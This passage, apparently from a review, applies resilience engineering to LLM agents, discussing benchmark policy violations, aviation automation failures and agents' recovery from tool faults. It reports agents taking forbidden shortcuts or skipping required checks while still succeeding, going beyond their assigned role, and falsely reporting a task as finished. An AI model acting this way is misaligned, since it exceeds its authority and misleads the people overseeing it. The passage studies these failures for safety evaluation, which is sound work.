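Agents make it possible to quantify this problem. Suppose a company tests its agent in 1,000 independent runs and none does harm. If the chance of harm in each run is *p*, the probability of 1,000 harmless runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, about three in 1,000. For any large number *n* of harmless runs, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

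If the company then runs the agent 50,000 times a day, the bound allows up to 150 harmful runs daily. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the company would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm in its test, but would then have about five harmful runs a day. To lower the bound to one harmful run a day, it would need about 150,000 harmless test runs.

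Even this loose bound assumes that the runs are independent and that someone can recognise harm when it occurs. If the 1,000 runs are fifty tasks repeated twenty times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the company has closer to fifty independent runs, and the bound rises to about 6%. Harm can also be hard to recognise, since a leaked report may cause no visible trouble for months.

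The bound does not hold if the real work includes conditions that were missing from the test. Let *f* be the share of real runs in which the scanner is down, *h* the chance that the agent uploads the report unscanned in such a run, and *g* the chance that it does so when the scanner works. The overall rate of unscanned uploads is *fh* + (1 − *f*)*g*. If the scanner worked in all 1,000 test runs, the test limits only *g*, and *h* could be anything from zero to one.

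Suppose the scanner is down in 2% of real runs and the agent then skips the scan half the time. At 50,000 runs a day, the scanner is down in 1,000 of them and 500 reports go out unscanned, more than three times what the bound seemed to allow. Testing on a random sample of real work would help, since 1,000 such runs should include about 20 with a broken scanner. But faults often come in clusters, so a sample taken in a good week may include none.

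Breaking the scanner on purpose is more efficient. If the agent never uploads unscanned in 1,000 runs with a broken scanner, the bound on *h* is 0.003. Since the scanner is down in 2% of real runs, that means at most about three unscanned uploads a day because of a broken scanner. This daily bound is fifty times tighter than the one from 1,000 ordinary runs, because the testers chose the hazard first, as Leveson recommends. The result covers only that fault, not the unforeseen ones that Woods calls surprises.

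### Reading the runs that succeeded

The white paper's other advice, to study how the work actually gets done, works much better for agents. Leveson sees no reason for accident investigators to study how things usually go right, because they already know that engineers designed the brakes and instructors trained the pilots. Nobody designs an agent's route through a task in that detail. Its developers know the instructions and the final result, but have to read the log to find out what happened in between. A harness can record every action, which makes an agent's work far easier to study than a nurse's work on a ward.

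In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in successful runs on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. A benchmark that scores only the outcome gives the same mark to an agent that bypasses an authorisation and one that follows every step. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 contained at least one violation. The models completed between 18% and 58% of tasks on all four attempts when these runs were included, but no more than 24% when they were excluded.

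These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Cao and colleagues counted unanswered customer questions as violations, along with policy breaches, so not all of their "corrupt successes" are unsafe. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own. The researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand and found flaws in the benchmark, including successes that the simulation produced by accident.

The definition of a violation matters just as much in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), which presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's log against them. Sharma and colleagues looked at 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that had perfect scores on a successor to τ-bench, and found that 48 broke at least one rule. Many of the breaches were trivial, such as messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. Others were shortcuts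 of the kind that worries Leveson. For example, the agent sometimes added up prices itself instead of using the required calculator. It correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, but it may get other sums wrong.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, named the more serious cases, in which an agent skips a check that the policy requires and reaches the right outcome only because circumstances are favourable. For example, it might issue a refund without checking whether the customer is entitled to one, and the customer happens to be. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports how often this happened in runs that passed, which a count of outcomes would treat as having gone right. With a plain agent, 25.4% of changes to airline records and 47.6% of changes to retail records lacked a required earlier check. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow reduced these figures to 15.6% and 34.7%.

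On at least one task, agents' ordinary successes look sound. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) covers agents that look up values in technical datasheets. The researchers wrote two simple rules that flag a correct answer if the agent never navigated the document or never cross-checked what it found. The rules caught the failures that the researchers had planted and flagged none of 207 correct answers from ordinary runs. Even if those answers were independent, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.4% on the rate of flagged answers. The rules would also miss an agent that took every step but used the wrong datasheet.

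Someone also has to decide which departures from a workflow matter. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may only fetch a product description directly from a catalogue, but searches the catalogue first and then fetches the right description. Although the answer is correct, only the owner of the workflow can say whether the forbidden search is acceptable. Leveson likewise argues that stakeholders have to define the boundaries of acceptable behaviour, since nobody can infer them from a plausible answer.

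Comparing successful and failed runs can show whether an agent could have done its job without crossing a boundary. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models four times each on 648 tasks and counted a run as clean if it completed the task without a forbidden action. On average, 33.7% of the runs on a task were clean, and the rest took a forbidden action or failed to complete the task. But 86% of tasks had at least one clean run, so a permitted route usually existed. In 35 tasks, agents succeeded only by crossing the boundary.

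Successful runs can also help to explain failures, as Hollnagel said they would. For *FIRE* (2026), researchers ran an agent twice on each task and used a success on one attempt as evidence that the agent could have avoided its failure on the other. They then added rules to the harness. One rule covers servers that stop running when the agent's command session closes. When the agent tries to finish, the harness tells it to restart the server so that it keeps running, and to check it from a later command.

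Even careful reading of an agent's logs can miss violations, because some of the facts that matter are not in them. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models on tasks in which an action was valid and the user had approved it, but it broke the organisation's policy because of something the agent could not see, such as an attribute of a customer or document. The tools returned business data with no hint of the rule. Wu and Gong reviewed all 600 runs by hand and had to correct 5.3% of the labels they had assigned to the cases in advance. A reviewer with only the agent's log could not have told the violations from the harmless runs.

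## Can an agent do the adapting that Safety-II expects of people?

The hospital secretary with her own checklist of blood-thinning medication knew what a normal plan looked like and which doctor to phone about a strange one. Hollnagel's case for trusting people's adjustments relies on workers like her. Nurses and air traffic controllers have years of experience, they often find out when an adjustment goes wrong, and their colleagues correct them.

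An agent's performance varies too, but some of that variation has nothing to do with conditions. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task under the same conditions can take different routes. Anyone defending an agent's variation on Safety-II grounds therefore has to show that the agent is adjusting its work to conditions.

Hollnagel is also suspicious of comparisons between people and machines, and in a set of slides he calls the analogy "strong but wrong". In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the habit of treating people as components of work systems, which they trace back to before the 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*. Hollnagel objects to managers who use training, design and automation to make people as uniform as machines. But it would be just as hasty to reason the other way and give a machine a nurse's freedom to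 adapt because its behaviour is flexible.

### The literal-minded machine

Woods made the sceptical case in his December 2025 talk on AI agents. He started from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one. It does what is right for the world in its model, which may be wrong in the real world.

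*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) illustrates this with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pitching up too far. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS responded in a way that would have been correct if the reading had been true. It could stop after ten seconds, but while the false reading continued, it started again five seconds later.

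The pilots in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed. The crew in the second followed the new procedure and tried to recover with a hand-operated wheel, but the aircraft was diving so fast that they could not overcome the forces on its tail. Their only option was to switch the electric controls back on, which restarted MCAS. Dekker and Woods call such automation strong because it has a lot of authority, and silent because the crew can't easily see what it is doing or will do next.

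An agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the scanner accepts the report, cannot open the file, and returns "0 items found". An agent that then uploads the report does what would have been right if the scanner had read the file.

Woods's second worry is that software agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to more capable machines, and that greater capability will make the consequences larger. He also thinks developers overestimate their algorithms' competence and underestimate how many exceptions and surprises arise in the real world. If he is right, people will tend to give agents more authority than their competence justifies. He mentions a study, without giving figures in his slides, in which AI assistance both helped and harmed as problem difficulty varied, and the AI's explanations did not improve how well person and machine performed together.

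He also sees failure mainly as poor coordination, since modern systems consist of many layers of people and software that depend on one another. His example is the Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer stopped critical services for many organisations that had no obvious connection with it. Long before language-model agents, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a paper on aircraft cockpits, suggested that problems with automation might be breakdowns in coordination rather than over-automation or human error.

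### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

The best evidence in the talk comes from Rayo and colleagues (2025), who re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to trace how mismatches developed between the automation, the crew and the actual situation, and how they were resolved. According to Woods, they found that automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to deal with a worsening situation, and can hide the misbehaviour of other systems. Crews could also be unsure which system had authority over which function.

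The finding that matters most for agents is that when one automated system compensates for the misbehaviour of another, it can take the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew find it even harder to recover. Suppose an engine gradually loses power and the autopilot keeps the aircraft straight by moving the control surfaces further and further. The heading and altitude look normal. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the crew take over an aircraft already close to going out of control, with little time to work out why. Rayo and colleagues describe such transfers of control as "bumpy, large, and late".

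This is decompensation, and an agent could cause it by repeatedly patching the output of a failing service. The person who is finally called must then work out both the original fault and the effects of an hour of patches.

Rayo and colleagues' findings mostly show what automation *can* do, and they come from events that had become serious enough for someone to report. Safety-II would also have us study flights where one automated system made up for another without anyone noticing and everybody landed safely, but these findings can't show how often that happens.

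The evidence in Perez Gago's *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* is more mixed. She analysed official investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 and found that crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately to system failures more often. This is a correlation, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways, but it counts against the idea that advances in automation simply make crews worse at recovery. However, automatic flight systems were among the systems whose failures crews handled worst, and hidden dependencies made it harder for crews to understand and predict an aircraft's behaviour.

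### What an agent can do that MCAS could not

MCAS followed a fixed rule and had no way to check whether its sensor was wrong. An agent can read an explanation and change its plan. *Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay by GitHub Next, a research group at the software company GitHub, gives three examples. If a service rejects a request because its format has changed, the agent can use the error message to rewrite the request. If a file has moved, the agent can search for it. If a response is marked as an error but contains the information the agent needed, the agent can use that information and continue. Ordinary retry code only repeats the same request.

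The essay argues its case without reporting success rates, and GitHub has an interest in the conclusion because it develops agent tools. The essay also claims that people can predict that an agent will reach its goal, even if its path varies. The runs that reached the goal but broke the policy on the way are a problem for this claim, because the goal was only part of what the company wanted.

The third example can also go wrong. Suppose the scanner returns the error "no sensitive items found in 2 of 14 pages". An agent that treats this as good enough will upload twelve unscanned pages. This agent dismisses a true warning, which is the opposite of MCAS's mistake of acting on a false sensor reading.

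Trained people also find it hard to know which evidence to trust. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes* (2024) discusses a stuck valve at a nuclear power plant. A higher than normal temperature reading downstream of the valve could have alerted the operators, but nobody had trained them to use that indicator after an incident, and it was behind a seven-foot-high instrument panel. The post then considers an automated control system in the operators' position. A controller like MCAS could not have gone to look behind the panel. An agent could check the indicator, but only if its harness gave it a tool for reading it.

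### Asking for help as conditions get worse

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* tested whether agents change their plans as trouble accumulates. Drawing on what hospital and clinic staff had told them, the researchers wrote twelve health care tasks, such as registering patients in an emergency department or monitoring them overnight in a sleep clinic. They ran each task five times with GPT-5.5 and five times with Claude Opus 4.8, for 120 trajectories. Each trajectory had a light, a medium and a heavy stage. At every stage, the model received bad news about the technology, the patient and the department, and replied with a plan of action and a separate assessment of the situation.

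In one trajectory, GPT-5.5 was registering a patient with a badly cut finger. In the light stage, the computer system timed out once, and the model planned to retry and continue. In the medium stage, the system timed out again and blood was soaking the bandage. The model planned to alert clinical staff and record the patient's details locally. In the heavy stage, the system was down, the manual fallback was unavailable and the patient's hand was going numb. The model planned to stop registering people, call the charge nurse urgently and report the breakdown to IT.

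| Plans, out of 120, in which the agent... | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sought any human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| left the core of the task to people | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| changed the task or its priorities | 5 | 82 | 115 |
| directed a concrete request to a particular role or team | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| went beyond its assigned role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

The medium stage is the most encouraging, because in 57 plans the agent asked for help while it could still make progress on its own, roughly as Woods's fire commanders do.

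However, the scenarios made this result likely, because the researchers wrote each update to remove some of the remaining ways to recover. By the heavy stage, leaving the task to people was often right. The models also only wrote plans. They called no tools, and no nurse had to respond to them. The results show that these models can recognise a worsening situation and describe a sensible response, but not whether an agent would stop retrying in practice or how its timing would compare with an experienced nurse's.

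The requests for help were often vague. All 120 heavy-stage plans included a request for human support, but only 62 gave a concrete task to a particular role or team. One of the others called for urgent help from all available clinical staff, so each person might assume that someone else would go. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned its own limits in 46 of its 60 heavy-stage assessments but in only 12 of its plans, so a nurse who received the plan would often not have been told about them.

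Going beyond the role is harder to judge. The researchers counted the registration agent as doing so when it told the patient to press on the bandage and keep the hand raised. Most people would probably want a receptionist to say this, but the same willingness could lead an agent to give medical advice it is not competent to give. The researchers recorded only that the behaviour occurred, not whether it was appropriate. One researcher did all the coding, with two other language models as discussion partners, and a second researcher reviewed it.

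### People and agents in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people and agents in a computer game about a shared resource. Players collect apples from six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each player wants as many apples as possible, but if the group is too greedy, the apples soon run out.

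The researchers added a bot that harvested constantly. They also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. These settings gave nine scenarios, which every group played in order of difficulty. Groups consisted of either people or GPT-4 agents, and both kinds played with and without communication. People sent short voice messages, while the agents sent texts of up to fifty words. After every scenario, the agents answered twenty questions about what had happened and saved the lessons in memory.

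The resilience score combines four measures: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players shared the apples, and how long each player waited between them. For each measure, the researchers compared the disrupted game with a baseline:

ρ = (*t* + *F*·*a* + *R*·*b*) / (*t* + *a* + *b*)

Here *t* is the time before the disruption, *a* is the length of the decline and *b* is the length of the recovery. *F* and *R* are the average ratios of the disrupted value to the baseline during the decline and the recovery. The paper defines *F* and *R* as integrals, but the researchers say an undisturbed group should score 1, which happens only if they are averages. The researchers then took the harmonic mean of the four results, which gives extra weight to the worst. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

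People scored higher than agents across all disruption settings. Their scores barely fell as disruptions became more severe, and communication helped them only a little. Without communication, the agents' scores fell sharply. With it, their scores were higher and held up in several intermediate scenarios, but still dropped when disruptions were both frequent and severe. People and agents took apples at similar rates. The researchers think people did better because they left the last apples, while the agents tended to take everything.

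The researchers then made the game four times as long and slowed the regrowth. They tested only people on this version, because the agents had run out of apples before step 250 even in the easier one. People who could communicate scored above 0.79 in every scenario, and human groups still had about 60% of the trees on average.

This is evidence of a gap, but the comparison is narrow. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models in the health care study. The agents received a text description of a scene that people saw on a screen, which may explain some of the difference. All the groups shared one baseline, so a group that plays badly gets a low score even if the disruptions hardly affect it. The people were playing a game, so the study provides little evidence about experts at work. The most interesting result may be that, without communication, the agents did worse as the scenarios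 got harder, even though they carried their lessons from one to the next.

### How an agent compares with a skilled operator

The evidence is clearest on knowledge of context. Skilled people know many things that nobody has written down. In Wu and Gong's experiments, agents broke policies because they had no access to the relevant fact. In an older article in Communications of the ACM, Dekker said that machines "can't detect subtle signs" the way a midwife or nurse can, and an agent that receives only text still can't see that a patient has gone pale. Agents may have an advantage with written knowledge. Hospital staff could never consult 2,000 policies, but an agent might search them all and find the three that apply, though applying a policy well is harder than finding it.

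The literature on accountability is mostly argument. A nurse who improvises has to answer for it, which gives her a reason to be careful, but someone else has to answer for an agent's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the common arrangement in which machines do the routine work and operators remain responsible for abnormal conditions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses several well-known accidents to argue that people can end up taking the blame for automated systems they had little control over. In the registration example, the charge nurse would become responsible for a patient who had already waited twenty minutes and whose hand was going numb.

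Agents don't get tired at the end of a night shift, but they can still lose track of a long task. The health care study also supports the earlier point that an agent's messages may not show strain. The researchers asked the models to fill in a standard workload questionnaire, and the average score rose from 29 out of 100 in the light stage to 66 in the heavy one. The researchers treated these scores as outputs and not as feelings. In their written answers, the models mentioned their own strain in only seven of 720 passages and never in a plan, so a supervisor who relied on the plans would have seen no sign of it.

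Speed helps an agent recover but makes it harder for anyone else to step in. An agent can read a long log and try a fix within seconds. MCAS moved the aircraft's stabiliser faster than the pilots could counter with the switches on their control columns. Rayo and colleagues found that misbehaving automation can speed up a situation and leave the crew less time to diagnose it. A person might have to match an agent's pace to stop it deleting files, but not to correct a document it had drafted.

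The last difference is that copies of one model may make the same mistake, while people make different ones. If two reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous reports and their misses are independent, both miss the same report only 0.25% of the time. In general, if each misses a share *q* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). With *r* = 0.5, this is about 2.6%, roughly ten times the rate for independent misses. If the two always fail together, it is 5%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Rayo and colleagues describe something similar in aircraft, where hidden connections can turn backup systems into a single point of failure.

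The value of *r* for copies of a given model has to be measured. Sampling makes the copies vary somewhat, and different models may vary more. In the medium stage of the health care study, GPT-5.5 left the core of the task to people in 19 of 60 plans and Claude Opus 4.8 in 35 of 60. In the apple game, every agent ran on GPT-4 and the groups repeatedly used up the apples. This looks like a shared mistake, but the experiment included no groups of mixed models, so it can't show whether variety would have kept the apples from running out.

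## How well do agents recover from faults and their own mistakes?

To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and then repair the fault or reach its goal another way. Suppose the scanner returns "0 items found" for a report full of customers' names. The agent has to doubt that result, work out whether the scanner is broken, the file is unreadable or its own request was malformed, and then get a proper scan. The agent could fail at any of these steps, and a benchmark that records only success or failure can't show which.

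Recovery also depends on whether the agent gets new evidence, such as an error message or a failed test, or only rereads its own answer.

### Correcting mistakes without outside help

According to *AI Awareness* (2025), Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often did not improve when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback or labels showing which answers were right, and some did worse.

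Review lowers a model's accuracy when it spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. If review fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. When *a* is 80%, fixing a fifth of the wrong answers adds four points, but spoiling just one in twenty of the right answers cancels that gain. If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, it can leave the right ones alone, so review can only help. An experiment that supplies such labels is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

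Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers rewarded it for accurate answers in the right format and reported that, during training, it began to reconsider what it had already written. Such passages often start with "wait" or "alternatively". *AI Awareness* also credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with correcting their own reasoning errors without being prompted. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date as a general statement about models, although a model that reconsiders its answer can also replace a right one with a wrong one.

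Asking a reasoning model to review its work again seems to bring little. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding self-correction methods to reasoning models, and suggests that these models already have correction built in. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main example is DeepSeek-V3, which Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, treats as the ordinary counterpart of the reasoning model R1. The gains may also be small because the models were already accurate. When a model is right 95% of the time, fixing a fifth of its errors adds one percentage point, and changing about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain.

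### Does it help to ask an agent to check its work?

An agent can check its work by running a test or inspecting a file, as well as by rereading its answer. *FIRE*, which added rules to a harness after comparing failed and successful runs, tested whether telling an agent to check its work is enough. The study used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three GPT-5.6 models, and ran each of the 14 command-line tasks covered by its rules twice under each of five conditions.

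| What the harness added | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 |
| Targeted rules | 17 |
| Generic review text at the moments when a rule would have applied | 10 |
| An instruction to verify the result before stopping | 11 |
| A request to reconsider the solution | 12 |

Targeted rules that told the agent which evidence to get helped, but interrupting it at the right moment or giving it general advice to verify did not. For example, when a task allowed only certain replacements in a file, the rule told the agent to compare the old and new versions mechanically before stopping. Agents with the targeted rules took the intended step in 22 of the 24 attempts that the researchers could classify automatically, compared with at most 14 of 24 in any other condition.

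But only 12 of those 22 attempts succeeded. One task required the agent to write a program whose output matched that of an existing one. The rule made the agent measure the difference in both attempts, but the agent could not write a matching program, so both failed. The overall result is also uncertain. The real rules' 25-point advantage over the generic text has a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 points, and the researchers co-founded the company that develops the software for running such rules.

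*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable, and proposes a monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools returned. It cites a benchmark in which Reflexion, a design where the agent writes itself lessons after a failure, handled combined stresses worse than a plain loop of reasoning and action.

Simple feedback can be enough. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a finding that, for agents that write database queries, raw error messages from the database worked about as well as feedback that explained the error in terms of the database's structure. The important steps were detecting the failure and trying again. If this holds more widely, a clear signal that something failed may give an agent much of what it needs to locate the cause.

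### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan scored noticing a fault separately from the steps that follow. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and an ordinary version, on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. In most runs, the harness injected one fault. Three kinds were loud, meaning the agent received an explicit error: a timeout, a tool reported as unavailable, or a complaint about an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter. The quiet kind was a call that appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

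Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detection of quiet faults may reflect general suspicion. The three loud faults all produced an error message, and their rates were within a point of one another, although a timeout calls for a different repair from a missing tool.

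These figures depend on what the agents wrote. Another model classified whether each agent's text treated the result as a problem, and it agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. An agent that distrusted a value without saying so would count as having missed the fault.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. One possible explanation is that extra deliberation helps them think of another action more than it helps them question a value. Both groups recovered about equally often. These results come from three pairs of models with a small allowance for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them.

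Kraishan also added a line to the two Claude models' prompts asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but detection hardly changed. In 2024, Sun and colleagues had found that a short warning helped models spot a faulty calculator's errors, but their models judged a single output on request. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may lose its effect when an agent is in the middle of a task and also has a plan to carry out.

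### Finding another route

A missing tool is easy to notice, but the agent still has to find another way to do the task. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hell or High Water*, a benchmark in which another way always exists. They took database questions with known answers and turned the queries into 4,450 functions. Each of the 830 test questions has at least two separate solutions, one that uses a single function and one that chains several together. The agent searches the collection for suitable functions, runs them as code and reads the output. When it first calls a function that would help, the harness can disable that function and return a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

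| Model | Accuracy, all functions working | Accuracy, one route disabled | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents could not reliably use such feedback to find a backup plan, even though it plainly described what had happened. In 53% to 66% of each model's failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, and in another 12% to 26% it appeared but the agent never used it. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three relevant functions, the fault reduced its accuracy only slightly. So the agents had most trouble finding an alternative among thousands of functions, and a company's agent with ten well-described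 tools may cope better than those in the table.

The results are also old for this field. Wang and colleagues tried reasoning models only in preliminary experiments, because of the cost, and tested nothing as recent as GPT-5.6.

### What agents do after an error

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They injected no faults, and catalogued what the agents did when they ran into trouble. The language model Gemini 3 Flash labelled the errors and recovery strategies in 4,032 runs, including some of its own. The table covers the 3,625 runs with at least one recovery strategy. The last column compares each model's runs that used a strategy with its runs that did not, and gives the lowest and highest differences among the nine models.

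| Strategy | Share of runs | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Break the task into steps | 86.8% | −8.2 to +31.5 |
| Look up the correct value | 79.8% | +0.5 to +27.6 |
| Retry with changes | 49.8% | −16.9 to +2.6 |
| Check prerequisites | 46.3% | −0.1 to +13.0 |
| Interpret the error message | 46.3% | −13.7 to +3.8 |
| Change strategy | 40.8% | −13.7 to +0.1 |
| Backtrack | 20.0% | −16.9 to +1.4 |
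| Retry unchanged | 12.1% | −36.2 to +0.8 |
| Skip the problem and continue | 11.1% | −17.2 to +0.1 |
| Switch tool | 7.6% | −18.4 to +1.3 |
| Use a fallback | 7.4% | −25.7 to −0.4 |

An agent can look up a value in a run that is going well, but it usually turns to a fallback because something has already failed. Hard tasks probably produce both more fallbacks and lower scores, as Pysklo and colleagues acknowledge. The last column is therefore not a success rate, and it doesn't show that using a fallback is a bad idea.

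The evidence against retrying an unchanged request is stronger, since runs that did this scored lower for eight of the nine models. But the agents in these tasks had to work out unfamiliar interfaces, and resending an incorrect request doesn't fix it. Retrying the same request makes more sense after a timeout. Agents waited before retrying in only 0.3% of runs, and the test environment probably gave them little reason to wait.

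The chance of recovery also depended on the type of error. When agents had the documentation for the service, 54.8% of the runs with errors in code or formatting still succeeded. No run succeeded when the agent chose the wrong function of a service, with or without documentation. Documentation also raised recovery from wrong parameters by 21.3 points, so part of a model's apparent ability to recover comes from information the harness provides.

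An agent may report success when a failure produces no clear error. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files using a feature that Box introduced in July 2025. Without the documentation, it tried an older interface, received empty responses, and reported that it had finished the job. With the documentation, it completed the task and checked the result.

### What the scores measure and miss

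The simplest score is the success rate after a fault, but this mixes recovery with general ability. Researchers therefore compare it with the success rate when nothing fails, and models can rank differently depending on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage. In the table from Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 is the most resilient of the five models by points lost (19), but joint last by share of accuracy lost (44.9%), because it started from a low base.

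Comparing an agent's runs with each other is an unreliable way to measure recovery, because the same agent can do a task differently each time. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, but two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with timeouts, renamed parameters or wrong values matched a fault-free run 59% to 60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%.

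That last figure is hard to interpret. Kraishan attributes the drop to the fact that retrying cannot restore a lost tool, but also says that each fault occurred once and that later calls behaved normally. If the tool did come back, some agents may have given up on it too early.

A score based on the end state can also miss a failure. The wrong values in Kraishan's study changed only what the agent read, so an agent that tells a customer the wrong balance still leaves the account correct, and the score counts this as a recovery. Agent-Diff is stricter in another respect. A task scores zero if the agent makes any change the task did not call for, so an agent that finishes the job but deletes someone's file along the way gets no credit.

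One successful attempt is also weak evidence that an agent can repeat the result. Without the added rules, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in *FIRE*, solved 86.2% of 87 tasks at least once in two attempts but only 64.4% both times. The rules raised the first figure to 87.4% and the second to 73.6%. They mainly helped the agent repeat solutions it could already find, so a score based on the better of two attempts would have missed most of the improvement.

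Other measures track how much effort recovery takes. In Kraishan's study, a timeout added about half a step on average and a renamed parameter added nearly two. The harness stopped every run after 15 tool calls, and 27% of runs reached that limit, so the results describe recovery with a small budget of tool calls. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) also sets explicit budgets, and it can replay the same faults for every agent. This makes comparisons fairer, although its simulated tools can produce only the faults its designers thought of.

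A study of household robots in a simulator, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), uses a more elaborate measure of recovery cost:

*C* = (1/*W*) Σ (Δτ / τ\*) · *g*

The sum covers each step from the disturbance until the robot is working acceptably again. *W* is the work that would normally remain at the moment of the disturbance. Δτ is the time the step took, and τ\* is the normal time. *g* measures how far planning, movement and lost progress or added risk exceed what is normal for that stage of the task. The robot control methods Reflexion and CoPAL had almost the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's. The method with the lowest recovery cost succeeded on only 38.5% of tasks, so a low cost is not enough by itself.

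The same study tries to measure Woods's graceful extensibility by increasing the severity of disturbances and recording the highest level at which performance stays acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPAL reached 0.85 and another method reached 0.21. But the study used disturbances chosen in advance, so it probably measured something closer to what Woods calls robustness.

### Which faults do agents now absorb?

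Agents are fairly good at recovering from faults that produce a clear error message and can be fixed by retrying or correcting the request. They can also replace a lost tool if a substitute is readily available. They are much less dependable when a tool returns something plausible but wrong, when they must search widely for a substitute, or when they have misunderstood how a service works. Agents may also succeed despite a fault by taking a shortcut that nobody would have approved, and none of these recovery rates can rule that out.

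Better models may not close these gaps quickly. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with several possible routes, reports that recovery rates were 37% lower for implicit failures than for explicit errors, and that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance did. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of the same models were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy when a function failed.

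Training agents to recover from errors looks more promising. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which trained agents on examples with injected tool errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Those were execution errors, so the result is weaker evidence that such training helps when a tool returns a wrong value without reporting an error.

The newest models in these studies are the GPT-5.6 family, but *FIRE* did not inject faults into their tools. The figures for quiet faults and disabled functions come from weaker models, so they are better evidence of which faults are hard than of how often a current frontier agent would fail.

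The model also can't correct some faults itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites a benchmark, AgentChaos, that disrupts the connection between the harness and the model. The disruptions reduced the share of tasks that agents solved on one attempt by up to 50 percentage points. If the model's reply never arrives, the model can't detect the fault, so the harness has to detect it and retry the request.

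## When does recovery itself cause harm?

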